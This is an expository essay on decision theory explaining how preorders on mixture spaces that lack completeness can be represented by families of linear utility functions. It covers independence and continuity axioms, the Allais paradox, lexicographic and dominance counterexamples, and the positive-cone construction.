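# Representing incomplete preferences over mixtures by families of linear utility functions

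## Mixtures, incomplete preferences and families of utility functions

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. A single utility function ranks every pair of gambles, since any two averages can be compared. But a person or a committee may rank some pairs of options and have no view on others, which makes their preferences incomplete. A natural way to represent incomplete preferences is to use a family of utility functions and count one option as at least as good as another only if every function in the family gives it at least as high an average.

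Suppose there are three prizes, b (bad), m (middling) and g (good), and two utility functions. Both functions assign 0 to b and 1 to g, but the first assigns 0.3 to m and the second assigns 0.7. A gamble that yields g with probability p and b otherwise has expected utility p under both functions. If p is 0.3 or less, m for certain has at least as much utility as the gamble under both functions, so m is at least as good. If p is 0.7 or more, the gamble is at least as good as m. If p is strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, the gamble has higher expected utility under the first function and m has higher utility under the second, so the two are unranked. The ranking is strict even at the endpoints. When p = 0.3, for example, m and the gamble tie under the first function, but m is ahead by 0.4 under the second, so m is strictly better.

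A single utility function cannot reproduce the gap between 0.3 and 0.7, because every gamble on g and b would have an expected utility above, below or equal to the value of m. A third function that gives m the value 0.5 would be redundant. Its expected utilities are always halfway between those of the first two functions, so it ranks one option at least as high as another whenever they both do.

### Mixtures

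The statement x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". The relation ≽ is a preorder if it is reflexive (x ≽ x for every x) and transitive (x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z). Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. Indifference, x ∼ y, means that both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold. If neither holds, x and y are unranked. A preorder is complete if it has no unranked pairs.

The options here are things that one can mix. Let xαy stand for the mixture with weight α on x and 1 − α on y, so that the gamble above is gpb. Mathematicians could simply take the options to be lotteries, but most of the theory needs only a few facts about mixing, and Hausner collected them in 1954 in the definition of a mixture space. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, use his axioms in the following form. A mixture space is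 a nonempty set with a mixing operation such that, for all elements x, y, z and all weights α and β from 0 to 1:

1. xαy = y(1−α)x. It does not matter which ingredient one names first.
2. xαx = x. Mixing a thing with itself changes nothing.
3. If xαz = yαz for some α other than 0, then x = y. Two different things stay different when one dilutes both with the same third thing in the same proportion.
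4. If α and β are not both 0, and γ = α + β − αβ, then xα(yβz) = (x(α/γ)y)γz. In a mixture of mixtures, only the final weights count.

The fourth axiom is simpler than it looks. If α = β = ½, then γ = ¾ and α/γ = ⅔, so the equation becomes x½(y½z) = (x⅔y)¾z. Both sides give weight ½ to x and ¼ to each of y and z.

A convex set is a set in a vector space that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Every convex set satisfies all four axioms when xαy means the weighted average αx + (1−α)y. Conversely, every mixture space is isomorphic to a convex set, so one can relabel its elements as points in a vector space and treat mixing as averaging.

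This equivalence depends on the third and fourth axioms. Herstein and Milnor, who brought the algebra of mixing into decision theory in 1953, used a weaker list of axioms. *A note on mixture sets in decision theory* (Mongin, 2001) gives small examples that satisfy the weaker list but are very unlike convex sets. One has just three elements, x, y and z, with xλy = y, yλz = z and zλx = x whenever 0 < λ < 1.

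To see why such oddities matter here, consider the functions that a representation has to use. A real function u on a mixture space is mixture-preserving if

u(xαy) = αu(x) + (1−α)u(y)

for all x, y and α. In the three-element example this equation forces u(y) = λu(x) + (1−λ)u(y), hence u(x) = u(y), and the same argument makes u(z) equal to both. Every mixture-preserving function is constant, and no family of them, however large, could represent a preference for one element over another. Mongin showed that the two extra axioms exclude exactly these cases: they hold if and only if the mixture-preserving functions can tell any two distinct elements apart, and if and only if the space is isomorphic to a convex set.

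For lotteries, the fourth axiom is the principle of reducing compound lotteries. Mongin gives an example with two gambles. The first pays $3 with probability ¼ and otherwise gives a ticket that pays $1 with probability ⅓ and $2 with probability ⅔. The second is the same with $1 and $3 swapped. Both gambles give $1 with probability ¼, $2 with probability ½ and $3 with probability ¼. But in a construction that imposes only Herstein and Milnor's axioms, they remain different objects, and the three-prize lottery to which both should reduce is not defined. Mongin saw little gain in such generality and recommended that utility theory use the stronger axioms, or convex sets outright.

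The standard examples of mixture spaces all involve uncertainty. Simple lotteries, which give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes, form a mixture space, and so do all the probability measures on a given space of outcomes. Another example is the set of finitely additive measures, whose probabilities add up over any finite number of mutually exclusive events but need not add up over infinitely many. One mixes two of these measures by averaging the probabilities they assign to each event. Acts that assign a lottery to each state of the world, perhaps one ticket if it rains and another if it stays dry, also form a mixture space, and one mixes two acts state by state. Because the states have no given probabilities, acts are useful for modelling people who are unsure what to believe as well as what to want.

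### Families of functions

A multi-representation of a preorder ≽ on a mixture space is a nonempty set U of mixture-preserving functions such that, for all x and y,

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

It follows that x is strictly preferred to y, written x ≻ y, when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U and u(x) > u(y) for at least one. Indifference holds when u(x) = u(y) for every u in U. The two options are unranked when u(x) > u(y) for some u in U and v(x) < v(y) for some v in U.

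On lotteries over finitely many prizes, a mixture-preserving function is an expected utility. A lottery is a mixture of its prizes, so its value must be the probability-weighted average of their values. The first function in the opening example therefore gives a lottery the value 0.3 times the probability of m plus the probability of g, and the second replaces 0.3 by 0.7. If we use these two values as coordinates, each lottery is a point in the plane. The sure prize m is at (0.3, 0.7) and the even gamble g½b is at (0.5, 0.5). They are unranked because neither point is at least as high as the other in both coordinates. A gamble with a 0.7 chance of g and a 0.3 chance of b is at (0.7, 0.7), which is higher than m in the first coordinate and equal in the second, so it ranks above m.

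People used families of this kind long before anyone axiomatised them. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, studies them for lotteries, and Manolo (2002), the pseudonymous author of a draft with the same title and abstract, gives first-order stochastic dominance as a familiar case. One lottery over money dominates another if, for every sum t, it offers at least as high a chance of winning t or more. The family that represents this relation consists of the increasing utility functions, and it leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked. For example, $50 for certain gives a higher chance of winning at least $50 than a coin toss between $0 and $100, but a lower chance of winning at least $100. Risk-averse people with increasing utility functions prefer the sure sum and risk-seeking ones prefer the coin toss, so dominance does not rank the two.

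When someone cannot choose between two options, they may be indifferent or their ranking may have a gap, and the two can look much the same from the outside. A small improvement to one option separates the two cases. Suppose x ∼ y, and let y⁺ be any option with y⁺ ≻ y. Then y⁺ ≽ y ≽ x, so y⁺ ≽ x by transitivity. If x ≽ y⁺ also held, then y ≽ x ≽ y⁺ would give y ≽ y⁺, contradicting y⁺ ≻ y. So y⁺ ≻ x. Under indifference, then, any improvement to one option, however slight, makes it strictly preferred to the other.

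A small enough improvement to one of two unranked options leaves them unranked, whereas any improvement to one of two indifferent options breaks the indifference. In the example, m and g½b are unranked. Raising the chance of g from 0.5 to 0.55 makes the gamble strictly better, but it remains unranked against m until the chance reaches 0.7. Unranked pairs behave this way in any multi-representation. Let x and y be unranked, with u(x) > u(y) and v(y) > v(x), and let z be strictly better than y. Mixing a small weight ε of z into y gives the option zεy, which is strictly better than y. Its u-value exceeds u(y) by only ε(u(z) − u(y)), which is too little to reach u(x) when ε is small enough, and its v-value is at least v(y). So zεy is still unranked against x.

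The test is conclusive only if the offered improvement fails to produce a preference. If it does produce one, the original options may have been indifferent, or they may have been unranked and the improvement too large to reveal it, as when the chance of g rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

### The theorem for complete preferences

The classical theorem covers complete preferences. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from axioms on preferences a numerical utility under which the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes. Herstein and Milnor recast the result in 1953. According to Denti's *Expected Utility* (2015), they wanted to avoid any topological assumption about the set of lotteries and to state continuity using only the mixing operation and the interval from 0 to 1.

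The theorem assumes two conditions on ≽ besides transitivity and completeness. Strong independence requires that x ≽ y if and only if xαz ≽ yαz, for every z and every α strictly between 0 and 1, so mixing x and y with the same z in the same proportion never changes their ranking. Herstein and Milnor needed only a weaker version of this condition. Mixture continuity requires that if xαy ≻ z for every α greater than 0, then y ≽ z. In other words, if a mixture of x and y is better than z however small the share of x, then y itself must be at least as good as z.

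Independence is a condition on preferences that does not follow from the existence of a mixing operation. For example, the possible proportions of coffee, milk and sugar in a cup form a mixture space, but McCarthy and colleagues remark that few people's preferences over such cups satisfy independence. The condition is much more plausible when the things being mixed are alternatives of which only one will come about, because then none of them can make another better or worse.

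By the theorem, a relation ≽ on a mixture space is complete, transitive, strongly independent and mixture continuous if and only if there is a mixture-preserving function u such that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that any other such function has the form au + c with a > 0. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

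Denti's proof uses completeness to assign a utility to each mixture m. Denti first treats the case with a best option g and a worst option b, and considers two sets of probabilities, those p for which gpb ≽ m and those for which m ≽ gpb. The first set contains 1 and the second contains 0, so neither is empty. By mixture continuity, both are closed, meaning that each contains its limit points. By completeness, every p from 0 to 1 belongs to at least one of them. An interval cannot be split into two nonempty closed sets with no point in common, so some p belongs to both. At that p the gamble gpb is exactly as good as m, and p serves as the utility of m.

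In the three-prize example, the only step that fails is the one that needs the two sets to cover the interval from 0 to 1. The first set runs from 0.7 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.3. Both are closed and neither is empty. No gamble on g and b is exactly as good as m, so comparisons with these gambles give m a lower limit of 0.3 and an upper limit of 0.7 instead of a single number.

A multi-representation drops only the completeness requirement. Transitivity, independence and mixture continuity all remain necessary. A set of functions replaces the single function, and x is weakly preferred to y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least the value it gives y. Uniqueness also weakens, as the superfluous third function for m showed. The classical theorem is a special case. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by sets of scalar-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and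 Thomas, 2017) states that one mixture-preserving function represents a preorder exactly when the preorder is strongly independent, mixture continuous and complete.

### Doubts about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed the completeness axiom but doubted it. In a passage that McCarthy and colleagues quote, they called it "very dubious" whether an idealisation that treats the axiom as valid is appropriate or even convenient. Early in their book, they allow that it may be more realistic to admit cases in which a person can say neither which of two alternatives is preferable nor that they are equally desirable. They add in a footnote that points on the same indifference curve are not such cases. They considered it "a question of fact" whether people really have such gaps in their preferences. They were more willing to assume that alternatives can be mixed. They argued that anyone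 who can imagine two situations can also conceive of facing one or the other with given probabilities, whereas the ability to compare any two situations is open to question.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept the completeness axiom for a tactical reason. Economists of the time preferred indifference curves to numerical utilities because the curves seemed to assume less. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that the curves also presuppose completeness. If some options are not comparable, the curves do not exist, and if all are comparable, probabilities yield numerical utilities and the curves are unnecessary. This is a good answer to those economists, but it gives no independent reason to think that preferences are complete.

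They also saw what might replace the theorem if the axiom were weakened so that at most one, rather than exactly one, of "u is better", "v is better" and "they are equal" holds. They wrote that this would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they found more complicated and less satisfactory and did not propose to treat systematically. They never published the details. Aumann guessed that they had in mind a mapping from lotteries into a partially ordered Euclidean space, and added, in a comment that Manolo quotes, that "it is not clear to me how this approach can be worked out". The map that plots m at (0.3, 0.7) is of this kind, with one coordinate for each function in the family.

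In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) considered every axiom of expected utility inaccurate as a description of people, but he also found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", as a requirement of rationality. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complex for an honest judgement. In his most telling example, someone prefers cocoa to a lottery that gives coffee with probability 75% and tea with 25%, prefers the lottery to cocoa when the odds are reversed, and declines to name the exact odds at which the preference flips. None of this seems irrational. The example has the same structure as the three prizes, with cocoa in place of m and a range of odds in place of a break-even point.

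The completeness axiom can also be dropped for reasons other than an individual's hesitation. Manolo notes that a decision maker may consist of several agents with different aims, such as a coalition in a bargaining game, and that the most common welfare ordering in economics, Pareto dominance, is incomplete. Pareto dominance ranks one social state above another when nobody is worse off and somebody is better off. In such cases each utility function in the family represents one person's preferences, and options are left unranked when those preferences conflict.

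The standard objection is that gaps in a person's preferences can lead to bad trades. Someone who holds the gamble with a 0.55 chance of g may swap it for m, and then swap m for the gamble with a 0.5 chance, because m is unranked against both gambles. Neither trade goes against a preference, yet the person ends up with something strictly worse than what they started with. The objection has some force against a person who treats unranked options as interchangeable. But an incomplete preference permits these trades without requiring them, and a trader who remembers the first gamble can refuse the second swap. The example does show that incomplete preferences need some rule for sequences of choices if they are to guide action well, and the relation ≽ does not include one.

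Aumann looked for a single function that gives strictly better options strictly higher values, without requiring the converse. For the three prizes, the function with m at 0.5 qualifies. But we cannot tell from that function alone that m and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of g are unranked. In a multi-representation, the family determines the relation completely, including which pairs are unranked.

The remaining question is which conditions on a preorder guarantee that it has a multi-representation. It is easy to see that any relation defined by a family is transitive, strongly independent and mixture continuous. The converse does not always hold. McCarthy and colleagues found, to their surprise, that on some very large mixture spaces a preorder can have these properties without having a multi-representation. Herstein and Milnor's theorem therefore cannot be generalized simply by dropping completeness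 and replacing the utility function with a family.

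## Checking the axioms: independence and continuity

A preorder that fails strong independence or mixture continuity has no multi-representation. Both conditions are easier to check than the existence of a suitable family of utility functions, and one well-chosen set of options is enough to show that a preorder fails one of them.

### Why both conditions are necessary

Suppose that a family U represents ≽. Take any x, y and z, and any α strictly between 0 and 1. For every u in U,

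u(xαz) − u(yαz) = α(u(x) − u(y)),

because the terms in u(z) cancel. Since α is positive, the two differences have the same sign. So every function in U gives xαz at least the value of yαz exactly when every function in U gives x at least the value of y. That is strong independence.

For mixture continuity, suppose that xαy ≻ z for every α greater than 0. Then every u in U satisfies

αu(x) + (1−α)u(y) ≥ u(z)

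for each of these α. Now let α go to 0. The left-hand side tends to u(y), and a weak inequality survives a limit, so u(y) ≥ u(z). This holds for every u in U, hence y ≽ z.

The conclusion cannot be strengthened to y ≻ z. If y = z and x ≻ y, then every mixture xαy with α > 0 is better than z, but y is not better than itself.

When preferences are incomplete, a small change to a gamble can also eliminate a strict preference. In the three-prize example, a 0.7 chance of g is strictly better than m, but mixing in any share of b, however small, leaves the gamble and m unranked. This cannot happen with a single utility function, and Archimedean axioms exclude it. For complete preferences, either an Archimedean axiom or mixture continuity, together with transitivity and independence, yields the classical theorem, according to *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021). For incomplete preferences,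 *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) reports that models always lack one of the two properties, and the proof above shows that a multi-representation has to keep mixture continuity.

### Where independence is plausible

In the coffee example of McCarthy and colleagues, independence fails for anyone who likes black coffee and plain milk equally but likes white coffee better than either. Let x be the coffee and y the milk. If x ∼ y, strong independence gives x½y ∼ y½y = y, so the half-and-half drink cannot be better than plain milk. A mixture-preserving function always reaches its maximum at a pure ingredient, so if one represented preferences over drinks, the best possible cup would contain only coffee, only milk or only sugar.

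A coin toss between a cup of coffee and a cup of milk never yields coffee with milk, so liking coffee with milk is no reason to violate independence.

Even for gambles, independence has critics. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which presents a computer-checked proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, describes it as often the most controversial of the axioms, mainly because of a paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953. One version involves two choices:

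- A: $3,000 for certain, or B: a 0.8 chance of $4,000.
- C: a 0.25 chance of $3,000, or D: a 0.2 chance of $4,000.

If n stands for winning nothing, then C is A¼n and D is B¼n. By strong independence, anyone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D. Many people choose A and D instead, a pattern called the common ratio effect. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) traces many violations of independence to an attraction to risk-free prospects, and A is the only risk-free option of the four.

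Dropping completeness does not allow these preferences, because if every function in a family gives A at least the value of B, every function also gives C at least the value of D. But someone can choose A and D without having these preferences. If they do not rank A and B, they cannot rank C and D either, and choosing A and D then does not violate independence. One person's pair of choices is therefore weak evidence against independence, although a pattern that runs the same way across many people would still need an explanation.

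Economists also dispute how common the effect is. In 2024 McGranaghan and four co-authors argued that random error can produce the same pattern. If the expected utilities of A and B differ by d, those of C and D differ by only d/4. Errors of the same size will overturn the smaller difference more often, so even a person who maximises expected utility may choose A over B more reliably than C over D. When McGranaghan and her co-authors asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, they found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations have biases of their own. They propose to infer a preference only when an option wins more than half of the choices. Since d and d/4 have the same sign, this kind of error does not bias their test. In 143 experiments from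 an earlier survey, the test detects the common ratio effect in 41% and its reverse in 7%. In the data of McGranaghan and her co-authors, it detects each in 10%, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the experimenter's choice of prizes and probabilities.

The standard reply to Allais is that independence is a requirement on rational preferences, not a description of actual ones. Choosing between C and D is like entering a draw that ends with nothing three times out of four and otherwise leads to a choice between A and B. The losing draws are the same whatever one chooses, so they seem to give no reason to switch from A to B. Someone who prefers safety can answer that a person who ends up with nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 may feel worse than one who never had a sure thing, in which case "nothing" is not the same outcome in both problems. Accepting the standard reply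 also means conceding that families of expected utilities will describe many people badly. The reply is more convincing when the aim is to work out what someone with gaps in their preferences ought to prefer.

### Rival versions of the axioms

Work on incomplete preferences often starts from slightly different axioms. Three of them are easy to confuse with strong independence and mixture continuity:

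- **One-way independence:** if x ≽ y, then xαz ≽ yαz, for all z and all α strictly between 0 and 1.
- **The Herstein–Milnor condition:** for all x, y and z, the set of weights α from 0 to 1 with xαy ≽ z is closed, and so is the set with z ≽ xαy.
- **Weak continuity:** for all x, y, z and w, the set of weights α from 0 to 1 with xαy ≽ zαw is closed.

One-way independence lets us add a common ingredient to both sides of a ranking but not cancel one. *The shape of incomplete preferences* assumes the two-way form. Shapley and Baucells (1998), in *Multiperson Utility*, and later Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, assumed only the one-way form and combined it with weak continuity.

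Despite its name, weak continuity is the strongest of the continuity conditions here. It lets both sides of the comparison vary with α, while the Herstein–Milnor condition lets only one side vary. Setting w = z fixes the right side, since zαz = z, and setting x = y fixes the left, so weak continuity implies the Herstein–Milnor condition. That condition in turn implies mixture continuity. If xαy ≻ z for every α > 0, the set of weights with xαy ≽ z contains every positive weight. Because the set is closed, it also contains 0, where the mixture is y, so y ≽ z.

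McCarthy and colleagues prove that a preorder satisfies strong independence and mixture continuity if and only if it satisfies one-way independence and weak continuity, so either pair gives the same theory. They prefer the first pair, partly because mixture continuity is simpler and more intuitive.

#### From strong independence and mixture continuity to weak continuity

McCarthy and colleagues derive weak continuity by placing the mixture space in a vector space, but there is also a short direct proof. It begins by making the right-hand side of the comparison stand still. Mix both sides of xαy ≽ zαw half and half with wαz. By strong independence this does not affect whether the ranking holds. The right-hand side becomes z½w, whatever α is, because the weights on z and w even out. The left-hand side becomes (x½w)α(y½z). If we write p for x½w, q for y½z and r for z½w, then

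xαy ≽ zαw if and only if pαq ≽ r,

and p, q and r do not depend on α.

It remains to show that the set of weights with pαq ≽ r is closed. This set is an interval, because if a ≽ r and b ≽ r, then aλb ≽ rλb ≽ rλr = r. An empty set or a single point is closed, so suppose the interval has more than one point. Let s be the mixture of p and q at one end of the interval, and let t be the mixture at another weight inside it. Then tαs ≽ r for every α > 0, and we need to show that s ≽ r.

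If all these rankings are strict, mixture continuity gives s ≽ r. Otherwise some mixture v = tαs, with α > 0, is exactly as good as r. The option halfway between v and s is also a mixture of t and s with positive weight on t, so v½s ≽ r ∼ v = v½v. Strong independence lets us cancel the half share of v from both sides, which gives s ≽ v ∼ r, so s ≽ r. The same argument works at the other end.

Mixture continuity concerns only mixtures that are better than z, while the Herstein–Milnor condition also covers mixtures that are worse. McCarthy and colleagues (2017) point out that the condition on worse mixtures follows given strong independence, so for a relation that satisfies strong independence, only the condition on better mixtures needs to be checked.

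#### From one-way independence and weak continuity to strong independence

Weak continuity implies mixture continuity, so only the cancellation direction of strong independence needs a proof. *Correlation Concern* (2021), a paper on people who may misjudge how the returns on their actions are correlated, adapts an argument from Shapley and Baucells. The paper deals with complete preferences, but the central step of the argument does not require completeness.

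Suppose that xτz ≽ yτz for some τ strictly between 0 and 1. We want to remove z and conclude that x ≽ y. Put λ = 1/(1+τ) and σ = 2τ/(1+τ). Then

xσz = (xτz)λx ≽ (yτz)λx = (xτz)λy ≽ (yτz)λy = yσz.

Both rankings in this chain follow from one-way independence. The equality in the middle holds because both sides contain x and y with weight τ/(1+τ) each, and z with the remaining weight. So a ranking at weight τ implies a ranking at the larger weight σ, where the mixture contains less z.

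We can repeat the step as often as we like. Starting from τ = ½, the weights are ⅔, ⅘, 8/9, 16/17 and so on. They get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so one-way independence alone never removes z entirely. Weak continuity implies that the set of weights at which the ranking holds is closed, so it contains the limit 1, where the ranking is x ≽ y.

Continuity has a similar role in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009). Its cancellation axiom gives independence only when the mixing weights are rational numbers, and a continuity axiom of Aumann's extends it to all weights.

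#### Why the weaker halves do not suffice

One-way independence and mixture continuity together do not imply weak continuity. McCarthy and colleagues show this with a relation on the interval from 0 to 1 that ranks 1 strictly above every other number and ranks all the others equally. If each number is the chance of winning a prize, this is the preference of someone who cares only whether the win is certain.

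One-way independence holds. If x ≽ y and y is less than 1, any mixture that gives y positive weight is also less than 1, and every option is at least as good as that. If y is 1, then x must also be 1, and the two mixtures are identical. Mixture continuity holds too. If xαy is strictly better than z for every α > 0, then every such mixture equals 1, so y is 1 and y ≽ z.

Strong independence fails, however. The option 1 is strictly better than 0, but mixing each half and half with 0 gives ½ and 0, which are indifferent. Weak continuity also fails. The mixture 0α1 is the number 1 − α, and the option 0 is at least as good as this mixture for every positive α, but not for α = 0, when the mixture is 1. The set of weights that satisfy the ranking is therefore (0, 1], which is not closed.

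This relation is complete, so the failure is not due to incompleteness. The relation also violates the Herstein–Milnor condition, since one side of the comparison was held fixed. For complete preferences, that condition and one-way independence are enough for the classical theorem.

One-way independence and the Herstein–Milnor condition are not enough when preferences are incomplete. On the unit square, let two points be indifferent if they have the same first coordinate and that coordinate is less than 1, and leave all other pairs of distinct points unranked. One-way independence holds because mixing any point with one whose first coordinate is less than 1 gives a point whose first coordinate is also less than 1. The Herstein–Milnor condition holds because, along any line segment, the points indifferent to a fixed point form the whole segment, a single point or the empty set. But (1, 0)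 and (1, 1) are unranked, while mixing each of them half and half with (0, 0) gives (½, 0) and (½, ½), which are indifferent. Strong independence therefore fails, and no family of linear utility functions can represent the relation. The relation also violates weak continuity, which allows both options to approach the edge of the square together.

### Two relations that fail continuity

A relation can satisfy strong independence and still have no multi-representation. The best-known example is the lexicographic order on the unit square, which ranks points by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. If the first coordinate is the probability of surviving an operation and the second is the probability of winning a prize, someone with this preference would give up any chance of the prize for the smallest increase in the probability of survival.

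Strong independence holds because mixing two points with the same third point multiplies the difference in each coordinate by α. A positive difference stays positive, and a tie stays a tie. To see that mixture continuity fails, take

x = (1, 0), y = (0, 0) and z = (0, 1).

The mixture xαy is (α, 0), which is better than z for every α > 0 because its first coordinate is larger. At α = 0 the mixture is y, which ties with z in the first coordinate and is worse in the second, so y ≽ z is false.

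The same triple shows that no family of linear utility functions can represent this preference. Every function u in such a family would have to satisfy u(y) ≥ u(z), by the limit argument, and u(z) ≥ u(y), because z ≻ y. All the functions would then give y and z the same value, so the family would make them indifferent, contradicting z ≻ y.

Strict dominance on the plane fails less dramatically. Let x ≽ y if x = y or x is larger than y in both coordinates. If the coordinates are the utilities of two committee members, the committee prefers a change only when both of them gain. Strong independence holds for the same reason as before. For continuity, take

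x = (1, 1), y = (1, 0) and z = (0, 0).

Now xαy is (1, α), which is larger than z in both coordinates for every α > 0. But y is larger than z only in the first coordinate and equal to it in the second, so y and z are unranked and y ≽ z is again false.

Aumann found mixture continuity too strong for his purposes and used a milder condition, which requires only that y not be strictly worse than z. The lexicographic order fails even this condition, because z ≻ y in its triple. Strict dominance satisfies it, because if xαy is larger than z in both coordinates for every α > 0, then y is at least as large as z in both, so z cannot dominate y. The sum of the coordinates also gives strictly better points higher values, which is the kind of function Aumann was looking for.

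McCarthy and colleagues regard the step from Aumann's condition to mixture continuity as fairly modest and normatively natural, and in many cases it is. If every slight improvement on y beats z, it is odd to have no view on how y compares with z. But the committee can explain why it has none, because its rule requires a gain for both members and moving from z to y does nothing for the second. A finite record of choices also could not show that the committee violates mixture continuity, because the violation involves a comparison for every positive α, whereas two strict preferences are enough to show an Allais reversal.

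The committee's rule nevertheless has no multi-representation. Any mixture-preserving function that respects strict dominance must assign (1, 0) a value at least as high as that of (0, 0), so any family of such functions ranks these two points, which the committee leaves unranked. The nearest relation with a multi-representation is ordinary dominance, where x ≽ y if x is at least as large as y in both coordinates. The two coordinate functions represent this relation, and under it the committee would accept a change that benefits one member and leaves the other equally well off.

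## Turning a preference relation into a cone and reading off the utilities

In ordinary dominance on the plane, x ≽ y when x − y has no negative coordinate, that is, when x − y lies in the upper right quadrant. This quadrant therefore determines the whole relation, and each of its edges corresponds to one of the two coordinate functions. The same method works for any preorder that satisfies strong independence. We collect the differences x − y for all pairs with x ≽ y into a cone and, if the cone contains its boundary, read the utility functions off its sides.

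### From mixtures to vectors

A mixture space has no subtraction, so one must first embed it in a vector space, where x − y is defined. Stone proved a general embedding theorem in 1949, and Hausner proved one for mixture spaces in 1954. According to McCarthy and colleagues, Shapley and Baucells were the first to apply the technique to multi-representations.

The vectors are expressions λ(x − y), where λ is a positive number and x and y belong to the mixture space M. We need to know when λ(x − y) and μ(s − t) stand for the same vector. Ordinary algebra would turn the equation between them into λx + μt = λy + μs. Dividing by λ + μ makes both sides mixtures:

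xαt = yαs, where α = λ/(λ + μ).

This condition involves only mixing, so it makes sense in any mixture space, and one can adopt it as the definition of equality. The definition is consistent because different things stay different when one dilutes them equally, which was the third axiom for mixture spaces. Addition works in a similar way. With the same α,

λ(x − y) + μ(s − t) = (λ + μ)(xαs − yαt),

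so the sum of two scaled differences is again a scaled difference. The resulting vector space is V = span(M − M). To place M inside it, choose any element x₀ as the origin and send each x to x − x₀. The choice of origin does not matter, because x₀ cancels from every difference. From here on, xαy is simply αx + (1−α)y.

For lotteries over b, m and g, a vector in V lists the changes in the three probabilities, in that order. Moving from a gamble with a 0.7 chance of b and a 0.3 chance of g to m for certain gives the vector (−0.7, 1, −0.3). The entries of each vector sum to zero, so V is a plane. With n prizes, V has dimension n − 1.

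Conversely, any nonzero list of changes that sums to zero is a multiple of a difference between two lotteries. The positive entries, rescaled to sum to 1, form one lottery, and the negative entries, with their signs reversed and rescaled the same way, form the other. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) writes the vectors of the cone in this form. The two lotteries have no prize in common, and each vector has only one such expression.

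### The positive cone

The positive cone of a preorder ≽ is the set

C = {λ(x − y) : λ > 0 and x ≽ y}.

Its usefulness depends on one fact: x ≽ y if and only if x − y is in C. If x ≽ y, then x − y is in C by definition. The converse needs an argument, because x − y might be in C only on account of a ranking between two quite different options. Suppose, then, that x − y = λ(s − t) for some s ≽ t. Rearranging gives x + λt = y + λs, and with α = 1/(1 + λ) this becomes

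xαt = yαs ≽ yαt.

The ranking on the right follows from s ≽ t by strong independence, which also lets us cancel t from the two ends to get x ≽ y.

This argument uses neither transitivity nor continuity, so *Representations of cones and applications to decision theory* (2022) represents reflexive relations by cones using independence alone. Transitivity makes C convex. If x ≽ y and s ≽ t, then xαs ≽ yαs ≽ yαt, so the sum of two vectors in C is also in C. Reflexivity ensures that C contains 0. Conversely, every convex cone in V defines a preorder on M that satisfies strong independence, and different cones define different preorders.

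A preference between two lotteries therefore depends only on the direction of the change from one to the other. Someone who likes m at least as much as a gamble with a 30% chance of g and a 70% chance of b will also accept a 10% chance of m in exchange for a 3% chance of g and a 7% chance of b, whatever the rest of the lottery contains. *The shape of incomplete preferences* makes the same point, that the part two lotteries share does not affect the preference between them. The person who cares only whether a win is certain breaks this rule, so no cone can represent that preference.

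The cone also distinguishes options that are indifferent from options that are unranked. If x − y and y − x are both in C, then x ∼ y. If neither is in C, the options are unranked, and if only x − y is in C, x is strictly better. C is the whole space V for a person who is indifferent between all options, and {0} for a person who ranks no two different options.

### Two kinds of closure

A convex set is algebraically closed if, whenever it contains all of a line segment except possibly an endpoint, it also contains that endpoint. McCarthy and colleagues prove that a preorder satisfying strong independence is mixture continuous exactly when its cone is algebraically closed.

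The two discontinuous relations on the plane have cones that are not closed. The cone of the lexicographic order contains every vector whose first coordinate is positive, and those with first coordinate 0 and a nonnegative second coordinate. It is a half-plane without half of its boundary line, so it contains (ε, −1) for every ε > 0 but not their limit (0, −1). The cone of strict dominance is the interior of the upper right quadrant, plus the origin. It lacks the rest of both edges, including the vector (1, 0), which leads from the committee's status quo to the change that benefits only one member.

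To see why a closed cone implies mixture continuity, suppose that xαy ≻ z for every α > 0. The vectors

α(x − z) + (1−α)(y − z)

are then all in C. They form a segment with endpoint y − z. If C is algebraically closed it contains y − z, so y ≽ z.

For the converse, take a segment whose points are all in C except perhaps its endpoint v, and let w be the point at the other end. One can write both vectors with a common scale and a common starting point, v = λ(x₁ − x₀) and w = λ(x₂ − x₀). To do this from v = κ(x − y) and w = μ(s − t), set β = κ/(κ + μ) and λ = κ + μ, and take

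x₀ = yβt, x₁ = xβt and x₂ = yβs.

Each point of the segment other than v has the form λ(y − x₀), where y is a mixture of x₁ and x₂. If all these mixtures are strictly better than x₀, mixture continuity gives x₁ ≽ x₀, so v is in C. Otherwise some mixture is indifferent to x₀, and the corresponding point z of the segment has −z in C too. The midpoint z′ of v and z is also in C, so v = 2z′ + (−z) is a sum of two vectors in C and therefore lies in C.

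The other kind of closure uses the weak topology, the coarsest topology in which all linear functionals on V are continuous. McCarthy and colleagues show that a multi-representation exists exactly when the cone is closed in this topology. A convex cone is weakly closed exactly when it is either all of V or an intersection of half-spaces {v : L(v) ≥ 0}, where each L is a linear functional.

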